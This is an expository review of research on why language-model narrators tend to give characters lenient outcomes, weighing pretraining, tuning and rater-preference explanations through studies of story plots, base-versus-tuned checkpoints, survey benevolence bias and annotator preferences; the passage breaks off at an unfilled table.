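If human text were the whole explanation, a model's stories should turn out about as well for their characters as comparable human ones. Tian and colleagues made this comparison with films in 2024. Their work is now mainly of historical interest because they used a 2023 version of GPT-4. They collected 819 Wikipedia synopses of recent English-language films, leaving out well-known ones that GPT-4 might have memorised. They changed the names, gave GPT-4 each film's title, genre and opening situation, and had it write a synopsis. Sixteen annotators with a background in English or story analysis then labelled 440 of the human and GPT-4 synopses, with three people reading each one. Agreement was decent but far from perfect, at 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

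The table shows the shares they report for four plots. The last column comes from a separate test in which they asked GPT-4 for a particular plot and checked whether it produced it.

| Plot | Human synopses | GPT-4 synopses | GPT-4's success on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady fall | 14.6% | 1.3% | 33% |
| Fall, rise, fall ("Oedipus") | 9.3% | 1.7% | 64% |
| Steady rise | 4.4% | 13.0% | 57% |
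| Fall, then rise ("Man in a hole") | Most common plot | More than half | 71% |

The first two plots end in ruin and account for 23.9% of the human synopses but only 3.0% of GPT-4's. If GPT-4 wrote about half of the 440 synopses, roughly seven of its protagonists are ruined, whereas copying the films' mix of plots would have produced more than fifty, a gap too large to be due to chance.

Inability doesn't explain this well either. GPT-4 succeeded with 64% of requests for an Oedipus plot, which ends badly, but wrote that kind of ending in fewer than 2% of cases when no plot was specified, so it has a strong default against it. Tian and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 struggles to write downward plots, and it managed a steady fall only a third of the time, but it did equally badly with Cinderella plots, which end happily.

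GPT-4's synopses also gave protagonists more positive emotions than the human ones did, especially from the midpoint to the end, and placed the major setback and the climax earlier. GPT-4 itself supplied the adjectives for these emotions, so that measurement is weaker than the annotators' labels. One annotator gave more direct evidence of easy forgiveness, complaining that in GPT-4's stories plans go as intended and the characters often settle conflicts by talking or through some community effort.

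Pretraining may still be a cause. Film synopses are a tiny part of GPT-4's pretraining text, and the rest could contain gentler stories. GPT-4 was also following an instruction, and the closest human text to a synopsis written on request may be a sample from a writing guide rather than a Wikipedia page. However, the prompt named the genre and set up the opening of a film, so a model that imitates its pretraining text well should have shifted its output a long way towards film plots.

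The study did not include a base version of GPT-4, so RLHF is only one possible cause of the gap. *The Storyteller in the Model* includes a stronger argument that RLHF changes a model's responses so much that their drift towards familiar plots is hard to trace back to storytelling in the training text. This is a good reason not to infer the pretraining account from a chat model's stories, but it is not evidence for the preference account, because later training can also preserve or exaggerate a habit the model already had.

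Later studies find related differences in other models. Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, compared 168 human science-fiction stories from Project Gutenberg with about 1,000 by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and their smaller versions. They scored each pair of characters +1 if the passages in which both appear are mostly positive and −1 if they are mostly negative. The average score was −0.06 for the human stories and between 0.24 and 0.66 for the four models. The human stories also varied much more than the models' stories. The method would score both a quarrel between two characters and a scene of two friends in danger as negative. The human stories are also old, which may account for some of the difference.

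*CASPER in the Machine* (2026) finds that models bring a character's story to a definite conclusion more often than human writers do, and that most human stories leave something open. A definite conclusion can still be a harsh one, such as the character's execution, so this finding is little evidence that models are more lenient.

The most recent comparison, Thennal and Hatzel's *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), used models much newer than GPT-4, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models wrote stories from 44 prompts on a Reddit writing forum, each of which already had several human stories. GPT-5 was then given one story and judged which of two others had the more similar plot. When the first story was human and the choice was between another human story and one by a leading closed model, GPT-5 picked the human one only 6.8% of the time,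 counting only the decisions it was most confident about. Human writers had evidently taken the same prompt in very different directions, while the models' plots stayed near the middle of that range.

A model that stays close to the typical story could be lenient without any bias toward kindness. If most human writers let the hero live, a narrator that always writes the typical ending will never kill him, just as one that always picks the likelier outcome will open every lock with a 70% chance of opening. The same habit would make the narrator harsh if most writers kill the hero. Thennal and Hatzel measured similarity and didn't report how the stories ended, so their results can't show which ending is more common. They also left out the base version of Olmo 3 7B because it didn't write coherent stories or keep to the word limit. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so a fair test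 has to give them the beginning of a text to continue.

### What a good imitator would do

A base model that imitates people well has no single level of leniency. It has to work out what kind of text it is continuing, and the outcome should follow from that:

probability that the door opens = sum over genres of (probability of the genre, given the prompt) × (probability that the door opens in that genre)

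In an invented prompt, a thief kneels at a guarded door and gets out her picks. Suppose the model gives a 50% probability that the text is a children's adventure, where such doors open 80% of the time, 30% that it is a heist novel, where they open 60% of the time, and 20% that it is a grim survival game, where they open 25% of the time. The door then opens in 63% of continuations. If an added opening sentence about the bodies of earlier thieves hanging from the wall changes the genre probabilities to 10%, 20% and 70%, the door opens in only 37.5%. If the true odds are 30%, leniency drops from 33 percentage points to 7.5 without any change to the model.

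A base model's average is therefore hard to interpret without the prompts behind it. A researcher could easily confirm the pretraining account by testing only cheerful fantasy scenes, or could reject it by testing only horror. Human continuations of the same scenes would help show whether the model is lenient because people write lenient outcomes for such scenes or because it copies people badly.

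Stated odds could come from a game log, where dice decide the outcome, or from a story whose hero is about to beat them, and a good imitator would give some weight to both. The thief's role also matters, because in adventure stories the heroine comes to harm less often than guards and hired hands do. The same climb at the same odds should therefore go better for "you", the player's character, than for an unnamed porter. If a base model showed no such difference, the case that it had learned from novels to protect protagonists would be much weaker.

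A base model's leniency may depend on the format of the prompt. If the prompt looks like a user's request to an assistant, the model may continue it as an assistant would and let the attempt on the lock succeed. The same model could be harsh when continuing a plain horror story. Its leniency in the assistant format would then come from pretraining text about helpful assistants, not from fiction.

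## Comparisons of base and tuned checkpoints

The most direct way to locate the source of leniency is to give a base model and the chat model built from it the same risky scenes and count the outcomes. Leniency already present in the base model comes from its training text, while leniency found only in the chat model comes from later training. Laboratories rarely release the base versions of their leading models, so researchers mostly make such comparisons with open families such as Olmo and Qwen. The most relevant comparisons measured survey answers, verdicts on research proposals and the variety of a model's responses, rather than the consequences of choices in role-play.

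### Why a fair comparison is difficult

Researchers usually give a base model plain text to continue, while a chat model receives its prompt in a template, a fixed layout of special markers that separates the user's message from the reply. Some of the difference in their output may therefore come from the prompts rather than the training.

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured how varied OLMo 2 7B's responses were at each stage of its training. They drew 10 responses to each prompt and fed them in sequence to another base model, Qwen2.5-3B. The more the responses differ, the harder the last one is to predict from the nine before it, and the higher the score. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, and NoveltyBench, a test of how varied a model's answers are.

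| Checkpoint | Variety on AlpacaEval | Variety on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After final reinforcement learning | 0.281 | 0.303 |

SFT seems to cause most of the drop in variety, about 76% of it on AlpacaEval and 63% on NoveltyBench. But the base model was given its prompts as plain text, while the three tuned checkpoints were given theirs through the chat template, so the drop at SFT combines the effects of training and the template. The smaller drop from SFT to DPO is easier to interpret because both checkpoints used a template. Karouzos and colleagues cite earlier research in which chat templates themselves reduced variety, so anyone testing leniency with the same design could easily attribute an effect of the template to SFT.

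A template could also make a scene milder, because it makes the thief's attempt look like a request to an assistant. A researcher could measure this effect by running the chat model with and without its template. However, the model's plain-text output may not be typical of it either, because the model was tuned to respond within a template.

Base models also produce more unusable text, because they repeat themselves, start a new chapter or write the player's next move. In an invented example, the thief opens the lock in 40 of 100 base-model continuations and fails in 30, and the other 30 never reach an outcome. The chat model always finishes the scene, and the thief opens the lock in 55 of 100. If the researcher discards the unfinished scenes, the base model's success rate is 57%, slightly higher than the chat model's. If the researcher counts them as failures, the rate is 40% and the chat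 model looks much more lenient. Which model looks more lenient therefore depends on how the researcher treats unfinished scenes, a choice that a reader of the paper might not notice.

Khoriaty and colleagues multiplied their diversity score by a coherence factor so that nonsense, such as random letters, would not count as extremely diverse. The factor is low when each response is improbable on its own under the scoring model. The correction isn't fully reliable. In a check on synthetic examples using Qwen2.5-3B, scrambled responses scored 0.29 and coherent, varied ones scored 0.19, although the coherent ones should have scored higher.

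They also cut all the responses to a prompt to the same length, because their score depends on length, and dropped 111 of their 300 prompts because the common length was too short. A similar cut would be risky in a test of consequences. If the base model develops a scene slowly and the chat model resolves it in two sentences, the cut may fall before a consequence, such as a guard's arrival, appears in the base model's response.

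Sampling settings can also make a base model look more predictable than it is in ordinary use. Karouzos and colleagues reasonably used the same settings for every checkpoint, but their temperature of 0.6 was below the 1.0 recommended for the Olmo 3 base model. A lower temperature makes likely words even more likely. If a single word decided the thief's fate, with a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure, a temperature of 0.6 would raise the chance of success to 66% with no change to the model. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled only from the most likely words that together cover 95% of the probability, so a 3% chance of sudden death that depended on one word would never come up.

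Some base models, including Olmo 3's, were trained on assistant-style text. If a base model and its chat version are equally lenient, that text could still be the cause of the leniency.

### An early mistake about RLHF

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022) wrongly blamed RLHF for mode collapse in text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI then offered to developers. Mode collapse means that a model's output narrows to a few stock answers. When a prompt asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the model settled on 97.

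The post's original title attributed the collapse to RLHF. The author then heard from several credible sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on this model, changed the title, and told readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever the text mentioned RLHF. The author had discussed the model with dozens of people over several months, and none had questioned the assumption that it was trained with RLHF.

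OpenAI later disclosed that it had made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on responses written by people and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, did go through RLHF, and it did not settle on 97 on the same prompt. A follow-up comparison initially used davinci as the base model, but OpenAI had built both tuned models on code-davinci-002.

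The episode shows that preference tuning can't be assumed to cause leniency just because a lenient model is a chat model. Human preferences may still contribute, however, because raters had chosen many of the examples that text-davinci-002 imitated. Suppose a model writes forgiving endings 40% of the time, and raters give top marks to 20% of the forgiving endings but only 10% of the harsh ones. Among the top-rated examples, 57% are then forgiving. A model that imitates them becomes more lenient through SFT alone, but the increase comes from what raters like, so the demonstration account and the preference account are both right.

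The same discussion describes another model that shows the effect of a reward more clearly. Researchers had trained it to write text with positive sentiment, and it steered stories towards wedding parties regardless of how they began. The reward came from a weak automatic sentiment detector, which probably scored weddings as positive more reliably than other happy events. Ordinary preference tuning rewards many qualities besides cheerfulness, so the example shows only that a reward for pleasant text can override a story's plot.

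In an early test of storytelling by the older GPT-3 models, *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) collected 4,374 stories, an equal number from each of three OpenAI models. The prompts varied the supposed author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, as well as the intended reader and the type of story. Software then grouped the stories by vocabulary. The newest model, gpt-3.5-turbo, was the most repetitive and often reused names such as Amara, whatever author the prompt described.

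Hamilton suspects that too much alignment training caused the repetition, but the results don't show that RLHF in particular was the cause. One of the two older models had gone through RLHF and the other only through instruction tuning, yet the software found no coherent topic in most stories from either. The obvious change came with gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI had further tuned for conversation. This fits the demonstration account at least as well as the preference account. The study is only weak evidence about leniency, because Hamilton did not test a base model and a story about Amara can end in any way.

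### Chat models give kinder survey answers

The best evidence that later training makes a model kinder comes from survey questions. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that stand in for human respondents choose kinder, safer or more socially approved answers than people do. The researchers used 406 multiple-choice questions from three large surveys of political and social attitudes and from a study of decisions about risk. They gave the model a real respondent's background, had it answer as that person, and compared its answers with those of the real people.

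To measure the bias, they ordered the options from least to most benevolent and weighted each by its position divided by the number of options, so a question with four options has weights of 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The bias is the average weight of the model's answers minus that of the human answers. If one model answer in ten moves up by one option on such a question, the bias rises by 0.025.

The average bias across all models and categories was small, at 0.027. On a four-option question, that amounts to about one answer in nine being one step too kind. The bias was larger for harm aversion (0.066) and for social desirability (0.059), which is the tendency to present oneself favourably. Both correspond to roughly one answer in four moving up a step.

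Li and colleagues then compared base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 at five sizes. The instruct version was more benevolent at 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, with the largest increase at 32 billion. At 3 billion, the base version was slightly more benevolent. They conclude that the bias enters mainly after pretraining.

This result counts against the view that pretraining explains everything. It fits both the preference account and the demonstration account, but can't separate them because an instruct model has been through all the later training stages. It also leaves some room for the pretraining and amplification accounts. The comparison measures only the change from base to instruct, so it doesn't establish whether the base models were already kinder than people. If they were, tuning may have exaggerated an existing tendency.

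The comparison is also weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests. Li and colleagues don't explain how they prompted the base models, so a difference in prompt format could account for part of the change. If the direction of change at each of the five model sizes were a coin toss, at least four would still go up 19% of the time. The paper is an unfinished draft that refers to 18 models but lists results for 23.

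The "emotional softening" category sounds closest to what players complain about, but it showed no clear shift. The average was 0.001, and individual models ranged from −0.034 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.080 for GPT-4o-mini. Chat models' bias is therefore mainly toward avoiding harm and looking good, rather than being uniformly softer than people. This might make a narrator reluctant to injure the thief without making every guard sentimental. But these are answers about values, and a model whose survey answers favor avoiding harm could still describe a fatal fall when a story calls for one.

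#### Playing a person and predicting one

In the same paper, Li and colleagues also studied how chat models take on a character by asking three of them the same questions in different ways. The bias never disappeared, but it was largest when the model answered as itself, smaller when it played a person, and smallest when it predicted which option that person would choose.

The gap between playing and predicting suggests that these models can represent people as less kind than the characters they play. Similarly, GPT-4 could write plots that end in ruin on request, though it rarely did so by default. A narrator might therefore be less forgiving if prompted to predict what this particular guard would do before writing the scene. The experiment included no base models, so it can't show whether the tendency to play people too kindly began in pretraining.

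The researchers also rewrote the personas to be antisocial, selfish and tolerant of harm. A model that can play such people well should give less benevolent answers than the average person. The rewritten personas lowered the scores on fairness, emotional softening and charitable interpretation of others. But scores on harm aversion, helpfulness towards others and social desirability never fell below the human average, and the rewritten personas sometimes made the answers slightly kinder.

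A game master that can't play malicious personas convincingly would struggle to play a cruel guard. Li and colleagues interpret this limitation as the loss of an ability through alignment training. That goes beyond their evidence, since they didn't give the malicious personas to base models, which may never have played such people convincingly either.

Their method for removing the bias gives a further hint about its nature. They ask the model each question twice, once with the persona and once with only a neutral description of a survey respondent, and then correct the probability of each answer:

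corrected probability ∝ probability with the persona ÷ (probability without it)^α

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the model chooses the merciful answer 60% of the time when playing a harsh guard and 70% of the time without a persona. With α at 0.5, the corrected share is 50%. In Qwen3-32B, an α of about 0.5 brought all six categories close to the human average, and an α of 1 made the answers in several categories too harsh.

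Much of the benevolence therefore behaves like a default that the model applies across characters. A constant reward for pleasant answers would produce such a default, because it multiplies the odds of those answers by the same factor in every scene. A habit learned in pretraining could also produce one. The default isn't completely fixed, since turning on reasoning reduced the bias, but didn't remove it, in three model families that can reason before they answer.

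### A base model that approves weak research plans

A comparison of a newer Qwen model gave a very different result. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise badly designed research before anyone carries it out. A language model extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments, but not the results, from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. Reviewers' soundness scores divided the 1,099 proposals into 458 weak and 641 sound ones.

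On average, 12 leading models approved 74.0% of the weak proposals. This is a form of leniency, because the model predicts that a flawed plan will work. The reviewers had seen the full papers, including the results, so the researchers also had machine-learning experts judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved an average of 64.8% of the proposals these experts judged weak.

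Ho and colleagues suspected that instruction tuning or RLHF had made the models too agreeable, so they compared the base and instruct versions of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They used a standard prompt and a harsher one that told the model to judge a proposal weak unless it was clearly strong. The table shows the share of proposals each version approved.

| Prompt | Version | Weak proposals approved | Sound proposals approved |
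|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Base | 81.0% | 92.5% |
| Standard | Instruct | 80.8% | 92.8% |
| Harsher | Base | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Harsher | Instruct | 10.7% | 17.2% |

With the standard prompt, the base model caught 19.0% of the weak proposals and the instruct model caught 19.2%, a difference of about one proposal out of 458. The cause of the model's optimism was therefore present before instruction tuning, which favours the pretraining account. The result is also evidence against amplification in this case, because the base model already leaned heavily towards approval and tuning did not increase that tendency.

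Human writing could plausibly teach such optimism. People are more likely to write up experiments that worked than ones that failed, and novels tend to follow heroes who survive. A model that learned about research from published papers would have seen mostly plans that someone thought worth publishing. Ho and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they suggest a remedy may have to come during pretraining or earlier.

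The optimism may also come from assistant-style text in the base model's training data. The prompts asked for a detailed justification and a verdict, which are hard for an ordinary text predictor to produce consistently. A base model that does so was probably trained on many examples of instructions and answers. If so, the result rules out the later stages of training as the source of the optimism but doesn't establish that it came from text written by people.

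The harsher prompt affected the base model much more than the instruct model. It cut the odds of approving a weak proposal by a factor of about 320 in the base model and about 35 in the instruct model. Neither model judged the proposals well under this prompt, because both rejected nearly everything. The instruct model still distinguished sound proposals from weak ones slightly better, approving 17.2% of the sound ones and 10.7% of the weak ones, while the base model barely distinguished them.

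If the same holds for narration, an instruction such as "let bad choices end badly" would change a base model more than a chat model. Players might then find that a chat model stays lenient despite the instruction, even if tuning had not raised its default leniency. A base model might instead apply the instruction too broadly and kill every thief who tries to break in, even when the lock is easy to pick.

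The optimism was worse in larger models of the same family. Between 2 billion and 35 billion parameters, the share of weak proposals that the models caught fell from 31.0% to 19.2%, while the share of sound ones they recognised rose from 71.8% to 92.8%. Li and colleagues also found that benevolence grew with size in the Qwen models they tested. Testing leniency on a small model is cheaper, but might therefore underestimate the problem in a large one.

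The optimism also depends on how obvious the flaw is. Ho and colleagues replaced the datasets and measures in 100 sound proposals with ones from an unrelated field, and GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%. A similarly optimistic narrator would let a player fail at something absurd, such as breaking down a castle gate with a spoon, but would let them succeed too often at picking an ordinary lock with a 30% chance of success.

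#### Why the two Qwen results differ

The survey result suggests that the bias comes from later training, while the proposal result shows it already in the base model. The two results come from different generations of Qwen, and the newer base model may have been trained on more assistant-style text, which would shrink the gap between the base and instruct models. The proposal result also comes from a single pair of models, so it could be an exception.

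It may matter more that the survey questions are about a person's values, while the proposals require judging whether a plan is good. Developers train chat models to express kind and cautious values, but a model can learn to be optimistic about plans from reports of plans that worked. If narration follows the same division, surplus successes at tasks such as picking locks could come mostly from pretraining, while overly forgiving guards could come mostly from later training. This is speculative, but it is a reason to measure the different kinds of leniency separately instead of looking for one cause.

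### Variety falls at different stages

Neither Qwen comparison can separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning, but a comparison of Olmo 3's intermediate checkpoints can. Karouzos and colleagues made the most detailed such comparison, though they measured how varied the responses were rather than how kind. They drew 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks, converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how far apart the responses were on average.

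In Think, the reasoning version, most of the loss of variety came at SFT, which left little for DPO to remove. In Instruct, the loss was spread over SFT and DPO. The training data probably explain much of the difference. Think's SFT examples came from only two models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources.

Instruct's SFT began from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. This second round of SFT raised the remaining variety from 38% to 62% of the original level, so SFT can evidently widen a model's output as well as narrow it. DPO then removed 23 of those 62 points, or more than a third. Comparing only the finished models would not have revealed these changes, because Think ended up with 38% of the base model's variety and Instruct with 34%.

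Karouzos and colleagues also tested versions of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO. These kept 93% of the base model's variety on average, and nearly all of it in the one task that involved creative writing. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is therefore an unlikely cause of less varied stories, at least when the training doesn't reward the stories themselves.

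In the creative-writing task, the 16 stories from the base model had about as much variety as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with about 2.6 for the final Think and Instruct models. A judge model rated the tuned models' stories better than the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Returning to a base model would therefore give players more varied scenes but also many worse ones.

Less variety doesn't necessarily mean more leniency, since the base model's typical scene may end badly for the thief. The result is therefore most relevant to the amplification account, but it supports only the claim that common responses become more common, not that those responses are pleasant.

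Another measurement in the study raises doubts about whether variety in meaning tracks outcomes. A second program, which checked pairs of responses for contradictions, still found more contradiction than agreement in the tuned models' stories, even though the stories had become much more alike by the first measure. Two scenes about a thief at a guarded door can differ only in whether the door opens. They would count as nearly identical in meaning, although the outcomes are opposite for the player. A model could therefore lose or keep most of its variety regardless of whether it lets players fail as often as it should.

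If leniency depends on the training data as much as variety seems to, a result from one model family might not apply to another family, or even to another model tuned from the same base.

### The missing comparison

In a direct test, the base and tuned versions of one model would narrate the same risky choices at known odds, and researchers would count how often the player succeeds, gets hurt or is forgiven. No such test seems to have been published. The closest studies each lack an essential part of this design. The test of stated odds by Jang and colleagues had no story and no player to please, and the film study by Tian and colleagues had no base model. The Qwen comparisons include base models, but the models in them give opinions and verdicts instead of narrating events.

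The test is now practical because Olmo 3's checkpoints are public and a scene in which a thief tries a lock with stated odds of success is easy to score. Until somebody runs it, the checkpoint comparisons support a mixed explanation more than any single one. Later training probably makes models express kinder values, but at least one base model was already too optimistic about whether plans would work. It is unknown how much either tendency affects what happens to the thief in the role-play.

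## Which outcomes raters prefer

The preference account assumes that the people or models judging responses tend to pick the one with the more pleasant outcome. No published data seem to test this directly, because a test would need to record both which of two scenes raters chose and how each scene turned out for the character. The closest evidence, from raters' instructions and studies of what readers enjoy, suggests that raters could easily favour mild outcomes, but mostly for reasons other than a dislike of harshness.

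### What raters have to judge

Raters' instructions rarely mention how things turn out for a character. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) includes the full instructions for a set of ratings collected by NVIDIA. About 200 people in the United States scored responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A response earns a 4 for helpfulness if it is "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". Correctness covers factual accuracy and, where the prompt sets a task, how fully the response carries it out. A coherent response is clear and doesn't contradict itself.

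A harsh ending can score lower on helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Suppose a player types "I pick the lock and slip inside". In one response the thief gets in and finds the treasury, while in the other her pick snaps and a guard seizes her. A rater who reads the player's sentence as a request will conclude that only the first response fulfilled it, and will rate that response higher on helpfulness and correctness. If earlier turns established that the thief is an expert, the rater may also see her failure as a contradiction and mark the second response down for coherence.

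Safety is the other main goal of preference tuning, as Wang and colleagues point out, and many developers collect separate judgments of harmlessness. A rater checking for content that might hurt or offend someone could mark down a scene in which the guard breaks the thief's fingers. If raters are asked only which response is better overall, they may prefer a scene that leaves the thief an open door to one that puts him in a cell, because the open door gives the story more room to continue. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to score the mild scene higher even if no rater disliked harsh outcomes as such.

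Raters following the same instructions can also prefer the harsh scene. If the prompt asks for a grim survival game, the guard's arrival fits the request, and a rescue by an unknown ally would be incoherent. Their preference therefore depends largely on whether they treat "I pick the lock" as a request for the lock to open or as an attempt that may fail.

Raters also can't tell from a single response that a narrator is too lenient, because a character with a 30% chance of picking a lock will sometimes succeed. HelpSteer's raters scored each response on its own, so even a careful rater had no grounds for marking a success as too lucky. If raters even slightly prefer successes, these instructions contain nothing to offset that preference.

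In the HelpSteer data, helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence, but only about 0.25 with complexity and with verbosity. A rater who counts a failed lockpicking attempt as a failed task would therefore probably give it a low helpfulness score too. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later NVIDIA collection, 49.4% of raters' written reasons contained a word linked to correctness, such as "accurate", "missing" or "wrong". This also suggests that raters think mainly about whether a response did its job, though a keyword count is only a rough guide to what they had in mind.

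An unexplained rescue should lower a response's coherence score, but raters score coherence less consistently than helpfulness. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), which used about 1,000 raters, agreement was 0.79 for helpfulness and 0.43 for coherence, where 1 is complete agreement. Raters might therefore disagree about whether to mark down a response in which an ally conveniently turns up with a key.

Very little of this data concerns fiction. Wang and colleagues deliberately included many prompts that ask the model to summarize, rewrite or extract information from a text, and the average prompt was about 2,500 characters long. Tuning on such ratings could still make a narrator lenient. Blank and colleagues found that preference tuning can strengthen an agreeable habit even when the data contains no examples of it. Preference tuning could therefore cause the leniency even if raters don't prefer lenient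 outcomes.

### A measured taste for familiar text

Quality scores leave many of raters' choices unexplained. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) found that raters consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. A slight preference for pleasant outcomes could decide such ties, but so could many other factors, of which researchers have measured familiarity best.

Zhang and colleagues used the original HelpSteer ratings to measure this typicality bias. To hold quality equal, they selected 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had the same correctness score. As a measure of familiarity, they had a base model calculate each response's average log probability per token, and fitted this equation to the pairs:

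log-odds that response 1 has the higher helpfulness score = α × (average log probability of response 1 − average log probability of response 2)

If familiarity made no difference, α would be zero. The estimate was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. The 95% confidence intervals, about 0.43 to 0.71 and 0.51 to 0.79, both exclude zero, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

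The effect is moderate. With an α of 0.57, if the tokens of one response are typically 2.7 times as probable as those of the other (a difference of 1 in log probability), the more familiar response gets the higher helpfulness score 64% of the time. Most pairs differed by less than that. A response one standard deviation less familiar than its rival had about a 41% chance of scoring higher, and this rose by 17 percentage points, to about 59%, for a response one standard deviation more familiar. With GLM 4.5 the increase was 19 points.

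As a check, the researchers also used all 28,283 pairs, including those with different correctness scores, and adjusted for the difference. The estimates dropped slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

The response pairs were matched only on correctness, which weakens the result. A clumsy or garbled sentence is both improbable and unhelpful, so part of α may reflect a reasonable preference for clear writing. Matching the pairs on HelpSteer's coherence scores as well would have made the result more convincing. The raters also scored each response separately rather than comparing the two in a pair.

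Zhang and colleagues also ran a simpler test on four other preference collections, with 2,500 pairs from each. Five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. The test didn't control for quality at all, and the lowest figures could be chance. In one collection, GPT-4 chose the preferred responses, and the base models gave them the higher probability 58% to 60% of the time. Model judges may therefore also favor responses that base models rate as more probable.

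Preferring familiar outcomes is different from preferring pleasant ones, because a guard typically relents in a children's adventure but shoots in a survival horror game. Measuring a preference for pleasant outcomes would require a second term in the equation for how well the scene ends for the character. HelpSteer has no such score, and most of its prompts have no character. The typicality result therefore supports the amplification account but does not test the premise of the preference account.

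### What readers look for in an ending

A few studies have surveyed people about stories directly. The largest that covers endings, *End-to-End Story Plot Generator* (Zhu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It used an early open model to write 7,000 pairs of plots. The two plots in each pair developed the same premise, and human annotators compared them on five questions, three of which appear in the table.

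| Question | Plot A | Plot B | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is more interesting overall? | 32% | 42% | 12% | 15% |
| Which has more suspense and surprise? | 29% | 38% | 13% | 20% |
| Which has the better ending? | 30% | 37% | 9% | 24% |

The annotators answered "neither" more often about endings than about anything else. While developing their method, Zhu and colleagues noticed that some generated plots had no ending, and they had to tell the model firmly to write a clear one. In many pairs, the annotators may have chosen the "better ending" simply because it resolved the plot.

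A reward model trained on the annotators' answers to the question about endings predicted their answers on new pairs 67% of the time. That was the highest accuracy for any of the five questions, compared with 61% for overall interest. Something about the endings therefore guided the annotators' choices, and happiness is one possibility. Nobody appears to have labelled the endings as happy or unhappy, but doing so would allow a fairly direct test of the preference account using this old collection.

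Raters may also prefer closure, the feeling that a story is complete. In *Returning to the Start* (2024), paid evaluators compared stories from ordinary generators with stories from a system that relates the ending to the beginning. They preferred the related endings for closure, coherence and overall quality. Each comparison used 100 pairs of stories. A harsh ending can also provide closure, as when a thief passes a gallows in the first scene and is hanged from it in the last.

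Instructions and genre also affect which endings raters consider good. In *Modeling Protagonist Emotions for Emotion-Aware Storytelling* (2020), evaluators had to consider whether each story followed a requested series of emotions, so a cheerful ending was a fault if the request was "joy joy sadness". *StoryER* (2022) found that evaluations of scary stories tend to rely on their horror. Raters may therefore reward danger when they know a player wants it, but they have less reason to when they see a single turn without that context.

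Professional screenwriters have also compared story continuations, but their choices reveal little about which outcomes they prefer. In *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), they chose the better continuation in more than 4,000 pairs. Both continuations in a pair had to follow the same outline of key events, so the screenwriters were mostly comparing two ways of telling the same events. They gave no reasons for their choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, later wrote explanations for about 1,400 pairs on which it had made the same choice, but these are the model's guesses at what the screenwriters valued.

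Researchers have labelled stories by how they end, but without asking readers which endings they preferred. *Analyzing Features for the Detection of Happy Endings in German Novels* (2016) used equal numbers of novels with and without a happy ending, and trained software to distinguish them by the emotional tone of their words. The software scored 73%, compared with about 50% for guessing. The tone of the final 75th of a novel alone gave 67%. This passage can mislead because a catastrophe may come shortly before a happy ending, and the happy ending itself can be very short (about 250 words in *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea*). Labelling role-play scenes by their tone would probably lead to similar mistakes.

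#### Do readers mind sadness?

Psychologists have studied readers' tastes more carefully, though mostly with literary fiction. *Different routes to liking* (Mak, Faber and Willems, 2022) combined data from 270 people who read Dutch literary short stories. The readers rated how much they liked each story and how well adjectives such as "sad", "tragic", "suspenseful" and "beautiful" described it.

On average, a story's sadness had no clear relation to how much readers liked it. Some readers liked sadder stories more and others liked them less, while interest and beauty mattered most. These results are the best evidence against the premise that people simply prefer pleasant outcomes. If paid raters varied in the same way, their opposite tastes would largely cancel out, and a reward model trained on their ratings would not learn a strong general preference for happy scenes.

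This evidence has clear limits, however. Most of the readers were students, and all nine stories came from literary publishers. The stories all had an open ending that leaves the reader slightly alienated, so there was no plainly happy ending for comparison. Reading a sad story also differs from getting a bad result from one's own choice, and a player may enjoy a tragedy about someone else but resent one that happens to her own character.

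*Thrilling News Revisited* found that readers appreciated two news stories, about an accident and a kidnapping, more when the protagonist was likeable. Sympathy might also make readers hope that a likeable thief escapes, but that is different from enjoying the story more when she does. Much of the suspense comes from the chance that she will be caught.

### Judging a turn and judging a game

A paid rater reads one response, a reader finishes a whole story, and a player lives with the results of her choices over many turns. There is good evidence that readers and players can rank the same stories in opposite orders. *Choosing and enjoying violence in narratives* (Lagrange, Hiskes and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments in which participants read short stories about two characters in conflict, for example over noise. In one experiment, 480 people chose at two points how violently the protagonist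 would behave. In another, 295 people read finished versions of one of these stories without making choices. Both groups rated their satisfaction from 0 to 10.

| What the protagonist does | Average among people who chose it | Average among people who only read it |
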